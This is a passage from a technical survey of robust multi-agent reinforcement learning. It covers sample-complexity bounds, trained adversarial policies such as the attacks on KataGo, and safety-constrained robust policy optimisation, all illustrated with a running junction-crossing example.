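Even with a simulator, the number of joint actions grows quickly as agents are added. Ten robots with two actions each have 1,024 joint actions in every state, and 20 robots have over a million. Shi and colleagues sample every joint action. They also prove that any method using this kind of sampling needs a number of samples at least proportional to the largest number of actions that any single agent has, which is 2 in this example. Later work tried to close the gap between 2 and 1,024.

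In the table, H is the number of steps, S the number of states, Aᵢ the number of agent i's actions, and ε the most that any agent could gain by deviating. D is the smaller of H and 1 divided by the smallest radius. The bounds omit constant and logarithmic factors. The bounds for Jiao and Li's method and for the fictitious sets of Shi, Gai and colleagues are as Wang reports them.

| Work | Samples needed | What it changed or paid |
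|---|---|---|
| Shi and colleagues (2024) | SH³D × (product of all Aᵢ) / ε² | Samples every joint action; also finds robust Nash equilibria |
| Jiao and Li (2024) | SH³D × (sum of all Aᵢ) / ε² | Replaces TV balls with contamination sets, whose worst case is linear in the nominal row |
| Shi, Gai and colleagues (2024) | SH⁶D × (sum of all Aᵢ) / ε⁴ | Draws the TV ball around an average over the other agents' actions |
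| Wang (November 2026) | SH⁵D⁴ × (largest Aᵢ) / ε⁴ | Keeps a TV ball for each joint action; pays in H, D and ε |

The last three methods find only robust coarse correlated equilibria. Wang's algorithm starts at the last step and works backwards. In each state:

1. The agents play a one-shot game many times, each drawing an action from its own current probabilities.
2. The simulator returns a batch of next states for the joint action they happened to play.
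3. Every agent computes a plug-in robust backup from this same batch, with its own radius and its own values for the next states.
4. Each agent shifts probability towards actions that have done well.

The joint policy for that state is the average of play over all rounds. Each round needs a batch of next states because the robust backup is nonlinear, so no estimate from a single next state is correct on average for every nominal row. If all the radii were 0, one next state per round would be enough, and the number of samples would grow with 1/ε² instead of 1/ε⁴.

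Avoiding the product of action counts therefore helps only for large groups. With ten steps, radii of 0.1 and ε = 1, Wang's bound falls below that of Shi and colleagues once there are 18 agents with two actions each. With ε = 0.1, this happens at 25 agents.

Wang's settings require about 600 trillion samples for a game with 100 states, ten agents with two actions each, ten steps and a maximum return of only 10. This assumes radii of 0.1, ε = 1 and 95% confidence. The settings have to work for every game of that size. A typical game may need far fewer samples, but the theorem doesn't guarantee it.

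### How the choice of distance affects the cost

Robust learning with TV sets needs no more data than ordinary learning. For a single agent with a simulator, Wang and colleagues quote earlier results in which ordinary learning takes about 1/((1−γ)³ε²) samples per state and action, while robust learning with TV radius ρ takes about min(1/ρ, 1/(1−γ))/((1−γ)²ε²). With γ = 0.99 and ρ = 0.1, the second figure is a tenth of the first. Shi and colleagues find the same pattern in games.

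The saving in samples arises because the adversary can send the agent to the worst state from any state with probability ρ at every step. Differences between states then matter for only about 1/ρ steps, so the highest and lowest values differ by at most 10 instead of 100, and fewer samples are needed to estimate them with an error of 1. But that error is a tenth of the smaller range, instead of a hundredth of the larger one. Reducing it to a hundredth of the smaller range takes 100 times as many samples, which is ten times as many as the ordinary case needs for the same relative accuracy.

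χ² sets can be much more expensive. The corresponding lower bound multiplies the ordinary cost by 1 + δ/(1−γ) for radius δ, or 11 with δ = 0.1 and γ = 0.99, although a radius of 0.1 doesn't mean the same thing for χ² as for TV. The table of collision rates suggests why. If an evaluator estimates a true rate of 0.1% as 0, the worst case in the TV set moves by 0.1 percentage points, while in the χ² set it moves by 0.5. A χ² adversary magnifies rare outcomes, and with them any error in their estimated probabilities.

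KL sets have a similar weakness. The number of samples needed can depend on p_min, the smallest positive probability in the nominal kernel. Wang and colleagues show that when the radius is small enough, worst-case evaluation needs no more samples than ordinary learning. Once the radius exceeds log(1/p_min), about 6.9 if p_min is 0.001, the adversary can make any possible transition certain. The evaluator then only has to learn which transitions are possible, which takes on the order of 1/p_min samples per state and action.

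### Large state spaces and neural networks

All the bounds in the table grow with the number of states, which is enormous for a robot with a camera. One way to avoid this is to describe each state and action by d numerical features and assume that rewards and nominal transitions are linear in them. Given a simulator, the algorithm in *Taming the Curses of Multiagency in Robust Markov Games* needs about H⁹d³/ε⁴ samples, regardless of the number of states. Each agent's features depend on its own actions but not on other agents' actions, so d needn't grow with the number of joint actions. Zheng and Lin learn from live interaction with regret proportional to d√K, but they need the zero-value assumption and use features of the joint action. Without further structure, their d can be as large as the number of states times the number of joint actions.

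Ghosh, Atia and Wang (2026), in *Interactive Distributionally Robust Multi-Agent Learning with General Function Approximation*, replace linear functions with a general class, which could include neural networks. Their regret bound for live interaction depends on a coefficient for how well small errors on past data predict small errors under new joint policies, and on how accurately a second class of functions can represent the solution of the dual problem. It doesn't depend on the number of states or joint actions. In a small simulated game, the resulting policies held up better under changed dynamics than non-robust ones did. However, nobody has a practical way to calculate the coefficient for a large network, and more data doesn't help if the second class can't represent the dual solution.

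A network that represents ordinary values well may represent robust values badly. Ghosh, Atia and Wang (2025) note that robust values can lack a simple approximation even when the ordinary values have one, because the two reflect different dynamics. Blanchet and colleagues prove a 1/√n rate for neural networks, but they rely on a theory in which a very wide network behaves almost like a linear function of its parameters.

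For deep networks, these theorems mainly help identify what can go wrong, such as missing outcomes or a distance that magnifies rare ones. They don't give a floor for a particular trained policy, but a direct test can, for the conditions under which engineers run it. The floor of 8.2 from 100 crossings holds however many parameters A's network has, because the calculation uses only the outcomes.

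## Searching for the worst case with trained adversaries

Test crossings show how a policy performs with the partners engineers choose. The most damaging partner may do something nobody thought to try, and a large system has too many states for exact robust evaluation. Engineers can instead train a second program to look for that partner.

### Training an opponent against a frozen policy

The evaluator freezes the policy under test, called the *victim*, so that it stops learning. A *trained adversary* then plays against the victim many times and earns more reward the worse the victim does. Because the frozen victim is part of the adversary's environment, training the adversary is an ordinary single-agent problem that any standard learning algorithm can work on.

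This problem is often much easier than training the victim. *Beyond Reasoning* (2025) tested an agent called Solly that plays Liar's Poker, a game of bidding and bluffing. Small networks were enough for the adversaries, which each learned to play from one seat at a three-player table. They earned about 1.0 units per game against a version of Solly trained for 10,000 steps, but only about 0.25 against later versions.

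Keeping the victim's policy fixed during evaluation can underestimate the damage if the real system will keep learning. In *When Actions Disappear* (2026), the adversary blocks some of the victim's actions. In Leduc poker, a simplified card game, a normally trained victim's loss was 0.58 when the adversary blocked actions only during evaluation and 2.65 when the victim kept training under the attack.

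### Exploitability

In a zero-sum game, the *exploitability* of a policy π is the gap between what perfect play would guarantee and what π gets against its worst opponent:

Expl(π) = v − min over μ of V(π, μ)

Here v is the highest return that any policy can guarantee, and V(π, μ) is the return of π against an opponent with policy μ. The minimum is the robust value of π when the uncertainty set contains everything the opponent could do. An equilibrium policy has an exploitability of 0.

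Suppose a rock-paper-scissors player chooses rock half the time and paper and scissors a quarter of the time each. A win counts as 1 and a loss as −1, so v = 0. An opponent who always plays paper wins half the rounds and loses a quarter, so the player's exploitability is 0.25.

Outside zero-sum games, there may be no single v to compare with. In *Rethinking Adversarial Policies*, Liu, Chakraborty and colleagues (2023) omit v and define exploitability as the negative of the victim's lowest return. Omitting v doesn't change how policies rank, because v doesn't depend on the policy under test.

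### Which way the evidence points

Any adversary that training finds is one of the opponents over which the minimum runs. Its result therefore can't be below the minimum:

min over μ of V(π, μ) ≤ V(π, μ found by training)

The worst case is at least as bad as what a trained adversary finds, so the adversary's result gives an upper bound on the robust value and a lower bound on exploitability. Exact evaluation over a set that contains every real possibility gives a lower bound on the robust value. If a cautious calculation puts that lower bound at 1 and an adversary within the same set drives the return down to 2.8, the true worst-case return is between 1 and 2.8.

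A failed search is weak evidence that a policy is hard to exploit. Against the rock-paper-scissors player above, an adversary that settled on always playing rock would break even, which would suggest an exploitability of 0. A search can also fail because it was too short or because the learning algorithm was unsuited to the game. Solly's later versions are probably harder to exploit than the early one, but the results show only that an opponent can gain about 0.25 against them, and a stronger adversary might gain more.

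It helps to train several adversaries from different starting points and report the most damaging one. Each adversary gives a lower bound on exploitability, so the most damaging one does too, but the evaluator has to measure its win rate again on fresh games. If 20 adversaries each have a true win rate of 50% and play 50 games, the highest observed win rate will be about 63% on average.

Showing that exploitability is small requires a proof. Li, Wang and Jin (2026) give one in *Mean-Field Diffuser* for a method that uses recorded data to plan for thousands of interchangeable agents. Under assumptions that include smooth rewards and dynamics, they prove that the resulting policy is an approximate mean-field Nash equilibrium, with an error that shrinks like 1/√N for N agents. If a trained adversary gained more than such a bound allows, at least one of the assumptions would have to be false.

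Evaluators also use adversaries to compare training methods. Ding (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning*, does this for the fighting game Street Fighter. Ding froze the highest-rated policies from five methods of training two-player agents, then trained an opponent against each with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard learning algorithm. Ding uses each opponent's win rate to estimate the exploitability of the policy it faced, and recommends using the same algorithm and settings against all policies. This makes the comparison fair but incomplete, because a policy that resists PPO may still lose to other opponents. The benchmark therefore also lets people play against the agents.

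### How adversaries beat a superhuman Go program

The best-known example comes from Go, a board game in which players surround territory and capture each other's stones. KataGo, the strongest open-source Go program, learned by playing against itself. It combines a neural network with a search through possible continuations, and the number of *visits* measures how much it searches before each move. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023) trained adversaries against a frozen copy of KataGo.

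The adversaries could only place stones or pass, like any other player. During training, they could run KataGo's network on any position but couldn't read its internal weights. The method worked as follows:

1. The adversary began with a random network. A copy of KataGo might simply have turned into a slightly stronger Go player.
2. It played against KataGo and learned only from its own moves, since its task was to beat KataGo and not to imitate it.
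3. When looking ahead, it used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies.
4. It started against an early, weak version of KataGo. Once it won often enough, it moved on to later versions and then to versions that searched more.

The first adversary tricked KataGo into passing too early, then passed as well, which ended the game while the adversary was ahead under the scoring rules for computer Go. Training it took 20.4 days on one V100 graphics processor, or 0.13% of the compute used to train KataGo. Wang and colleagues then added a rule that stopped KataGo from passing when doing so could still change the result, and the adversary lost all of its next 1,000 games.

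They repeated the search against the protected version and found a second weakness. The *cyclic* adversary gets KataGo to build a large ring of stones, then surrounds the ring and captures it. KataGo typically estimates its chance of winning at above 99% for most of the game, often until one move before the capture. This adversary took 2,223 processor-days to train, about 14% of the compute used to train KataGo.

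| Adversary | KataGo's visits per move | Passing rule added | Adversary's wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passing | No search | No | 99.9% |
| Cyclic | No search | Yes | 100% of 1,048 games |
| Cyclic | 4,096 | Yes | 95.7% of 1,052 games |
| Cyclic | 4,096 | No | 97.3% of 1,000 games |
| Cyclic | 1 million | No | 82% of 50 games |
| Cyclic | 10 million | No | 72% of 50 games |

Wang and colleagues estimate that KataGo is already much stronger than the best human players with 4,096 visits. With 10 million, it takes more than an hour per move on high-end consumer hardware. More search helps, but 50 games are too few to measure how much, since the 95% confidence interval for the last figure runs from about 58% to 84%.

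If a win counts as 1 and a loss as −1, and the players take each colour equally often, then v = 0 by symmetry. The adversary's 97.3% win rate gives KataGo an average score of −0.946, so KataGo's exploitability with 4,096 visits is at least about 0.95, out of a possible 1.

Both adversaries lose to human amateurs, so they don't beat KataGo by playing Go well. KataGo earned its high ratings against opponents who play normally, and those games gave little indication of how badly it could do against one that doesn't. Hobbyists and professionals had used KataGo for years before this study, but Wang and colleagues know of nobody who had exploited either weakness.

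### Defences that stopped only the old attack

KataGo's developers responded in December 2022 by starting 0.08% of its training games from positions in which a cyclic attack was under way. The original adversary then won 0 of 50 games against a May 2023 network that used only 32 visits. The method used for the junction's collision rate gives an upper limit of about 5.8% on that adversary's win rate, with 95% confidence, but this limit doesn't apply to the worst-case adversary. After another 1,155 processor-days of training, the adversary won 47% of 400 games against the same network, even though KataGo used 4,096 visits.

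Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested three defences more thoroughly:

- **Prepared positions.** They attacked KataGo networks from December 2023 and May 2024, which had trained for longer on positions from known attacks.
- **Repeated attack and defence.** Over nine rounds, they trained KataGo against the latest adversary and then trained the adversary against the improved KataGo.
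- **A different network.** KataGo uses a convolutional network, which builds up its view of the board from small neighbourhoods. They trained a new Go program with a vision transformer, which can relate distant points directly.

Each defence worked well against attacks it had already met, but none withstood newly trained adversaries.

| Defence | New attack | Victim's visits | Adversary's win rate |
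|---|---|---|---|
| Prepared positions, December 2023 | "Gift" | 512 | 91% |
| Prepared positions, December 2023 | Cyclic | 4,096 | 65% |
| Prepared positions, May 2024 | Cyclic, with a larger ring | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds | Cyclic, from the final round | 65,536 | 42% |
| Nine rounds | Cyclic, trained separately | 512 | 81% |
| Nine rounds | Cyclic, trained separately | 4,096 | 4% |
| Vision transformer | Cyclic | 65,536 | 78% |

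The gift attack was new. In it, KataGo needlessly gives up two stones, and a rule against repeating earlier positions then stops it from recapturing. The adversary that plays this attack used 6% as much computation as its victim. The final adversary of the nine rounds used 26%, and the separately trained adversary used less than 5%.

The defences did make attacks harder. *Beyond the Board*, a summary of the study by the research organisation FAR.AI, reports that the second attack in the table won only 27% of games when KataGo used 65,536 visits. The separately trained adversary almost stopped winning at 4,096 visits. An evaluator who had trained only that adversary might have concluded that the nine rounds had made KataGo safe at high levels of search, but the final-round adversary still won 42% of its games at 65,536 visits.

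The nine rounds also show that a failed search is weak evidence of robustness. The adversaries from rounds five, six and eight did poorly against the versions of KataGo they had trained on, so these versions looked unusually robust. But the ninth adversary beat all of them, and Tseng and colleagues concluded that the earlier adversaries had got stuck during training.

A program that has seen many cyclic attacks can still lose to new ones. In a discussion of *Beyond the Board*, one of KataGo's developers points out that cyclic positions differ in many ways, such as the size of the ring and whether the group inside it can survive, and that the combinations are too numerous to list. These positions seldom arise when KataGo plays against itself, so it learns them badly, and any one adversary tends to find one or two flaws and no others. This would explain why fixing those flaws leaves so many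 more. Tseng and colleagues still think that training on a large enough collection of attacks might work. The difficulty is the amount of computation required, because in their nine rounds finding the attacks took 18 times as much as defending against them.

*Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* (Ju, Wu and colleagues, 2025) reports an encouraging result for a network that alternates convolutional and transformer layers. The researchers played 720 games against the original cyclic adversary from 24 openings that already contained a ring. The adversary succeeded in 23.9% of games, compared with 70.4% against a purely convolutional network of the same depth. But they didn't train a new adversary against their network. KataGo had cut the original adversary's win rate to 0 in 2023 and still lost to later adversaries, so it is unknown whether the mixed network would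 do better against new ones.

### Opponents that nobody would meet

The common objection that a trained adversary may do things no real opponent would do is weak in Go, because the adversary obeys the rules and an opponent who wants to win has every reason to copy it. One member of Wang and colleagues' team, an expert player, learned the cyclic attack from game records and won more than 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot without computer help. The attack worked even when the bot started with nine extra stones, an enormous advantage.

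In cooperative tasks the objection is much stronger. If two robots must lift a table, an adversary controlling one can refuse to lift. *Robust and Diverse Multi-Agent Learning via Rational Policy Gradient* (Lauffer, Shah et al., 2025) calls this *self-sabotage*, since the adversary also lowers the reward that its own role is supposed to earn. Every policy then fails, so the test shows only that the task needs two robots and can't distinguish a good partner from a bad one.

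Their remedy is to allow only *rational* adversaries, meaning policies that are a best response to at least one policy the victim might have had. In a game based on one of theirs, two teammates each choose left or right and earn 1 if they match and 0 if they don't. The second teammate can also wreck the task, in which case both lose 1. An unrestricted adversary always wrecks the task, whatever the victim does, but a rational one never does, because wrecking is not the best response to any policy. A rational adversary can still go right when the victim goes left, since going right is the best response to a teammate who goes right. A victim that always goes left therefore scores 0 in the worst case, but it can raise that score to 0.5 by picking a side at random.

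To find such adversaries, Lauffer and colleagues train each one to maximise its own reward alongside a helper, the *manipulator*. The manipulator acts so that the behaviour the adversary learns with it harms the victim. In a zero-sum game the restriction changes nothing, because the most damaging opponent is a best response to the victim.

An adversary restricted to rational play can still be dangerous. Suppose that B also loses heavily in a collision at the junction. Never yielding is still a best response to an A that always detours, so a rational B may drive straight at an A that goes. People sometimes drive like this because they expect everyone else to give way. The restriction does exclude a partner with a broken sensor or failed brakes, whose behavior is not a best response to anything. Such faults are a realistic danger, so tests for them need a different limit on the adversary.

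### Limiting the adversary's power

Liu and colleagues limit how often the adversary controls the partner. At each step, the partner follows the adversary's policy with probability ε, the *attack budget*, and its normal policy otherwise. With ε = 0 there is no attack, and with ε = 1 the adversary is unrestricted. Intermediate values could describe a hijacker who has only partial control of a drone.

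At the junction, B normally fails to yield 5% of the time. If an adversary that never yields controls B a fraction ε of the time, the collision rate is 0.05 + 0.95ε and "go" is worth 7 − 57ε. "Go" is better than the detour as long as ε is below about 5.3%. Reporting this threshold is more informative than giving only the unrestricted worst case of −50, because people can then argue about whether that much interference is plausible.

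The budget also limits the damage. With rewards between 0 and 1, Liu and colleagues prove that the victim's value can't fall by more than 2ε/(1−γ)². For γ = 0.99 and ε = 0.01 this bound is 200, which is uninformative because the value can't exceed 100. If the partner affects the victim only through the next state, the tight version of the simulation lemma from the first section lowers the bound to 49.75.

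A restricted adversary can still do harm. In simulated robot sumo wrestling, Liu and colleagues trained restricted adversaries that won as often as unrestricted ones but behaved much more normally, which would make them harder to detect.

The limit the evaluator picks plays the same role as an uncertainty set. A limit that is too loose produces failures nobody needs to worry about, and one that is too tight can exclude the partner that later causes an accident. Even within the limit, the trained adversary gives only an upper bound on the victim's worst-case return.

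### Searching for situations instead of opponents

Evaluators can also keep every agent's behaviour fixed and search for situations in which it fails. Samvelyan (2024), in *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds*, searches for failures in TiZero, a program that plays simulated football. The search repeatedly makes small changes to a starting situation, then has TiZero and a reference policy each play from it. It keeps the situations with the largest *regret*, which is how much worse TiZero does than the reference. A hopeless position produces little regret because no policy does well there. To avoid collecting many versions of one mistake, the search divides the pitch into 160 areas and keeps separate records for each. One failure it found involved the offside rule.

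Regret depends on the reference policy. If TiZero and the reference make the same mistake, the search won't notice it.

Gross, Betten and Spieker (2026), in *Testing for Coordination Failures in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, look for failures within a team whose members all behave as trained. They define a *coordination failure* as one that arises because the agents' choices don't fit together, although each agent does what it estimates to be best. Simulating every possible starting state would take too long, so their method, DisQ, first compares the agents' estimates of how much reward the team will get, which requires no simulation. It runs a test only if the gap between these estimates exceeds a threshold. Agents that share a reward should roughly agree, so if one expects 100 and another expects 20 from the same starting state, at least one of them is wrong.

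Gross and colleagues tested DisQ in four simulated environments, adding it to random testing and to a genetic algorithm, which creates test cases by altering and combining earlier ones. In most configurations, the tests DisQ selected exposed more failures than tests from the same method without it. A failure here means a total reward below a threshold based on the team's normal results, so some failures may come from one agent's mistake rather than poor coordination.

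DisQ needs access to each agent's value estimates, which many common learning algorithms don't provide. It also checks only the start of an episode, so it misses disagreements that develop later. A team can also fail without any disagreement. If A and B share a reward and each expects the other to yield at the junction, both predict a high return and both enter. The gap between their estimates is then zero, so DisQ would skip the test that ends in a collision.

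## Safety limits as well as returns

In DisQ's tests, a failure is a low total reward, and every robust value so far has been a return. Both choices make sense only if return measures what we care about, which is the third premise of the guarantee for a fixed policy.

A floor on expected return limits the probability of an accident, but how tightly depends on the rewards. At the junction, a floor of 5.2 for "go" keeps the collision rate at or below 8%. If passing earned 100 instead of 10, the same floor would allow a rate of up to 63%. The loss of 50 also covers only the harm to A, so A's return falls no further if a collision injures somebody in B.

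Designers can raise the penalty for collisions, but they have to guess which penalty leads to an acceptable collision rate. In a *constrained* problem, they specify the acceptable rate directly.

### A limit for every kernel

The designer defines a cost separately from the reward, for example 1 for each collision. Let C(π, P) be the expected total cost of policy π under kernel P, and let d be the limit. The robust constrained problem is

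maximise over π: min over P in 𝒫 of R(π, P)

subject to: max over P in 𝒫 of C(π, P) ≤ d

Suppose A's collision probability may not exceed 0.08. The table shows how "go" performs as the radius grows. The detour always has a return of 4 and no collisions.

| Radius | Lowest return of "go" | Highest collision rate | Within the limit? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (nominal model) | 7.0 | 0.05 | Yes |
| 0.03 | 5.2 | 0.08 | Yes |
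| 0.04 | 4.6 | 0.09 | No |
| 0.05 | 4.0 | 0.10 | No |

At radius 0.05, "go" and the detour have the same robust return, so they differ only in whether they meet the limit. At radius 0.04, "go" has the higher robust return but breaks the limit. The best permitted policy at this radius is to go with probability 8/9, which gives a worst-case collision rate of 0.08 and a robust return of 4.53. This policy meets the limit only on average over A's random choices, because the collision risk can still be 0.09 whenever A goes.

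Checking a finished policy against such a limit is no harder than computing its robust value. The evaluator runs the robust Bellman operator twice, taking a minimum for the return and a maximum for the cost.

Some evidence suggests that safety metrics need this check more than other metrics do. *Zero-Shot MARL Benchmark in the Cyber-Physical Mobility Lab* (2026) tested a multi-vehicle driving policy, trained in simulation, without changes in a more realistic simulator and then on small physical vehicles. Collisions increased in both settings and were the most consistent sign of degradation among the metrics.

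### Why a price on cost can fail

The usual way to find a policy that respects a limit is to put a price on cost, called a *Lagrange multiplier*. The agent maximises its return minus the price times the cost. The price rises while the cost is above the limit and falls while it is below. With a single known kernel this is well founded, because *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Has Zero Duality Gap* (2019) proves that the best value under the right price equals the best value under the limit. That equality is *strong duality*. (Grand-Clément uses the same term for something else, namely that the policy's maximum and the kernel's minimum can swap places.)

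With an uncertainty set, the kernel that is worst for return may differ from the one that is worst for cost. For example, a partner that permanently blocks the road ruins A's return without causing a collision, while one that cuts in at speed causes a collision without ruining A's return.

Ma, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Rectified Robust Policy Optimization for Model-Uncertain Constrained Reinforcement Learning without Strong Duality*, prove that strong duality can then fail. Their counterexample has two states, which we can think of as a robot at work or under inspection. The robot earns 1 per step at work and 0 during an inspection, after which it always returns to work. At each working step it requests an inspection with probability u, and a request succeeds with an unknown probability between 0.25 and 0.75. Let γ = 0.5, and suppose that the discounted number of inspections must be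 at least 0.1. Frequent success is worst for the return and rare success is worst for the requirement:

lowest return = 2 / (1 + 0.375u)

lowest number of inspections = 0.25u / (1 + 0.125u)

The best policy that meets the requirement has u = 0.42 and a return of 1.727. Suppose the requirement is replaced with a bonus for each inspection. If the bonus is below 2.45, the robot does best by never requesting an inspection, which breaks the requirement. Above 2.45, it does best by always requesting one, which cuts its return to 1.455. At exactly 2.45, these two policies are equally good, and both are better than u = 0.42. No bonus therefore leads to the right policy, and the multiplier method's value of 1.755 is higher than any permitted u can achieve.

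If the success probability were known, this wouldn't happen. Every step is either work or inspection, so the two discounted totals would always add up to 2, and a payment of 1 would make all values of u equally good, including the right one.

Ma and colleagues mention earlier work that recovers strong duality by considering a different set of policies. In the inspection example, a robot can reach 1.755 by flipping a biased coin once at the start, which gives it a 45% chance of requesting inspections throughout the run and a 55% chance of never requesting any. This satisfies the requirement on average, but in 55% of runs nobody inspects the robot. Ma and colleagues also caution that a duality gap doesn't prove every price-based algorithm will fail.

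### Rectified Robust Policy Optimization

Their own algorithm, RRPO, uses no prices. It treats the return as one more requirement, with a target that moves. In each round it estimates the policy's robust return and its robust value for every constraint, and then does one of three things:

1. If a constraint value is below its threshold by more than a tolerance δ, it changes the policy to raise that value and ignores the return.
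2. If the constraints are satisfied but the robust return is more than δ below the current target, it changes the policy to raise the return.
3. If everything is within tolerance, it saves the policy as a candidate and resets the target to that policy's return.

In the published pseudocode, the third case leaves the policy unchanged. If the estimates were exact, the loop would then repeat that case forever, so an implementation needs a way to keep improving the return.

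The guarantee covers the policy that RRPO returns after T rounds. Its robust return falls short of the best permitted one by at most an error that shrinks like 1/√T, plus a term proportional to c, the largest TV distance between corresponding rows of any two kernels in the uncertainty set. The tolerance δ has the same form, so the policy may also break its limits by an amount proportional to c. This amount grows with the uncertainty set, and more training doesn't remove it. At the junction, a radius of 0.05 gives c = 0.10. Developers could compensate by training against a stricter limit, if they can work out the constant that multiplies c.

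An earlier version of the theorem left out the terms in c, an error that came to light in a public review discussion. A competing method by Kitamura and colleagues avoids these terms but needs 16 times as many rounds to halve its error, while RRPO needs four times as many. Both parts of RRPO's guarantee also assume that robust evaluation is accurate and that every policy visits every state with at least some minimum probability under its worst kernel.

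Ma and colleagues tested RRPO on three simulated tasks. In a grid with a short path past hazards and a longer safe one, RRPO learned the safe path, while a similar algorithm without robustness learned the short one. In Mountain Car, a car has to climb out of a valley without exceeding a speed limit. When they raised gravity by 20%, RRPO broke the limit much less often than the non-robust algorithm. The third task, a simulated running robot with an energy limit, was the only one where they compared RRPO with a robust multiplier method. RRPO earned more reward than that method while staying within the limit. A robust method without a limit earned the most reward but used too much energy.

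### Limits against an adversarial policy

In *Optimistic Policy Learning under Pessimistic Adversaries with Regret and Violation Guarantees*, Ganguly, Pandit and Ghosh (2026) describe outside influence as a policy instead of a set of kernels. The next state depends on the agent's action, the adversary's action and random noise. Their example is a car merging into a busy lane, where an aggressive merge may provoke another driver to block it. A wide enough uncertainty set contains the induced kernel of every adversarial policy, so their claim that a fixed set can't capture such reactions is too strong. But their approach has the advantage of not needing a nominal model in advance.

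They replace the multiplier with a *rectified penalty*. Writing U for the expected safety score and b for its required minimum, the agent maximises

min over adversaries of [ return − λ × max(b − U, 0) ]

A multiplier rewards an agent for being safer than necessary, whereas the rectified penalty is zero for any policy that meets the requirement. If a policy is safe against every adversary, only its worst return matters. If some adversary can make it unsafe, a large λ ensures that this adversary determines the policy's worst-case score. At the junction with radius 0.04, always going exceeds the collision limit by 0.01 and gains 0.07 in robust return over the best permitted mixture, so λ must be above about 6.7 for the penalty to outweigh that gain.

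The algorithm, RHC-UCRL, repeats the following steps:

1. Fit a group of neural networks to the data so far. Where their predictions disagree, the dynamics are still uncertain.
2. Choose the agent's policy by solving the penalised problem under the most favourable dynamics that fit the data. This optimism makes the agent explore.
3. Choose the adversary's policy to do the most damage to that agent under the least favourable dynamics that fit the data.
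4. Play one episode with both policies and add the result to the data.

Ganguly and colleagues prove that the average regret and the average violation per episode both approach zero, provided the dynamics are smooth and the model's error estimates are reliable. Their measure of violation doesn't let safe episodes offset unsafe ones, but it uses the adversary that the algorithm actually played, which may be weaker than the worst one. The total violation can also keep growing while the average shrinks. If the total grew like the square root of the number of episodes, it would be ten times larger after 10,000 episodes than after 100, even though the average would be a tenth as large. The bounds also contain a factor that grows exponentially with the length of an episode, so they guarantee little for long tasks.

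In CartPole, where the agent balances a pole on a cart, RHC-UCRL approached the maximum reward of 500 and kept its cost below the limit of 30. Without a safety limit, the algorithm's cost exceeded 30 after about 1,000 episodes and stayed above it. In a task with a swinging pendulum, the version without a safety limit earned more reward but was unsafe throughout the evaluation. These tests show that robustness to an adversary isn't enough to make an agent safe. Ganguly and colleagues didn't test a multiplier, so their results can't show whether the rectified penalty works better than one.

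### Whose cost counts

When several agents learn together, a safety limit can apply to their average cost or to each agent's cost separately. *Constrained Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in Imagination* (Shmueli and Shperberg, 2026) limits the average, which requires only one penalty weight for the team. With ten robots and a limit of 0.08 collisions per crossing, one robot could then collide in 80% of its crossings if the other nine never collided. Separate limits would prevent this but require a penalty weight for each agent.

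Separate limits can also prevent a safe joint policy from being an equilibrium. *Constrained Cost-Coupled Stochastic Games with Independent State Processes* defines a joint policy as an equilibrium if every deviation either breaks the deviating player's own limits or fails to benefit that player. Suppose each vehicle has a limit on damage to itself, and B is a lorry that collisions barely damage. B can stop yielding and push A over A's limit while staying within its own. A joint policy in which B yields is therefore an equilibrium only if B would gain nothing by ceasing to yield.

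Agents can instead share a limit. *Provably Learning Nash Policies in Constrained Markov Potential Games* (2023) studies limits on costs that depend on everyone's actions, and requires the equilibrium to satisfy all of them. Shared limits protect A from B but don't determine how to divide the permitted risk. If two robots both want to go and their collision rates can total at most 0.08, then 0.04 each is an equilibrium, and so is 0.08 for one and 0 for the other.

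*Nash Equilibria in Games with Playerwise Concave Coupling Constraints* (2025) traces the equilibrium existence results for separate limits to Debreu in 1952 and for shared limits to Rosen in 1965. Both results rely on payoffs that are suitably concave in each player's own strategy. Returns in Markov games generally don't meet this condition, so the results don't carry over directly.

Strong duality can also fail in a team whose dynamics are known exactly, as *A Distributed Primal-Dual Method for Constrained Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning with General Parameterization* (2024) notes. Suppose two robots receive a reward of 10 if both lift a load and nothing otherwise, and no more than half of all rounds may include a lift attempt by either robot. With a shared signal, they can lift together half the time and average 5 per round. If each decides independently, their best policy is to lift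 with probability 0.29 each, which averages 0.86. No penalty on attempts leads them to this policy, because at a penalty of 10 per round with an attempt, they are indifferent between always and never lifting, and prefer both to anything in between.

### Safety while learning

RRPO's guarantee covers only the final policy. The policies it tries during training may break the limits, which is harmless in a simulator but would be harmful on a road. Shmueli and Shperberg's results show how much the final policy can differ from earlier ones. They trained a team controlling a simulated four-legged robot with a cost limit of 25. The average cost was 83 after 800,000 interactions and 17.4 after a million.

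Their method, CA-MAMBA, does most of its learning in a simulator trained on real data. In 17 of 18 runs, the simulator underestimated cost, typically by about a third. They derived a safety margin from the model's error, using an argument like the simulation lemma, but once the average total variation error exceeds 0.16, the margin is larger than any possible gap between predicted and actual cost. They therefore set the penalty per unit of cost from measured costs. If the penalty settles, the average cost meets the limit, but there is no bound on how many episodes exceed it. In simulated battles where the cost was the number of units lost, CA-MAMBA met five of 12 nonzero limits after 100,000 interactions and never met a limit of zero.

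A stricter approach is to require every deployed policy to meet the limit. *Probably Safe Sim-to-Real Transfer with Lifetime Validity* (2026) does this by testing each candidate before it replaces the current policy. No amount of data can certify an unsafe candidate. The bound on how much data is needed to certify a safe one rises with the gap between simulation and reality. On three simulated transfer tasks, with 20 training runs each, the method met its safety requirement and collected more reward than the other safe methods, including *SPiDR* (2025), which trains entirely in simulation and has to meet the limit on its first real deployment.

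A *shield* goes further and restricts the agent at every step. In *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues (2026) estimate a range for each transition probability from earlier data or a simulator. Their shield then tracks how much risk of an accident the agent may still take, assuming the worst transition probabilities within those ranges.

Suppose A has to pass two junctions with a total accident probability of at most 0.08, and going has a collision probability of up to 0.05 at each. If A goes at the first junction, the remaining allowance v must satisfy

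0.05 × 1 + 0.95 × v ≤ 0.08

so v is at most about 0.032. At the second junction the shield lets A go with a probability of at most 0.032/0.05, or about 63%, and A has to detour otherwise.

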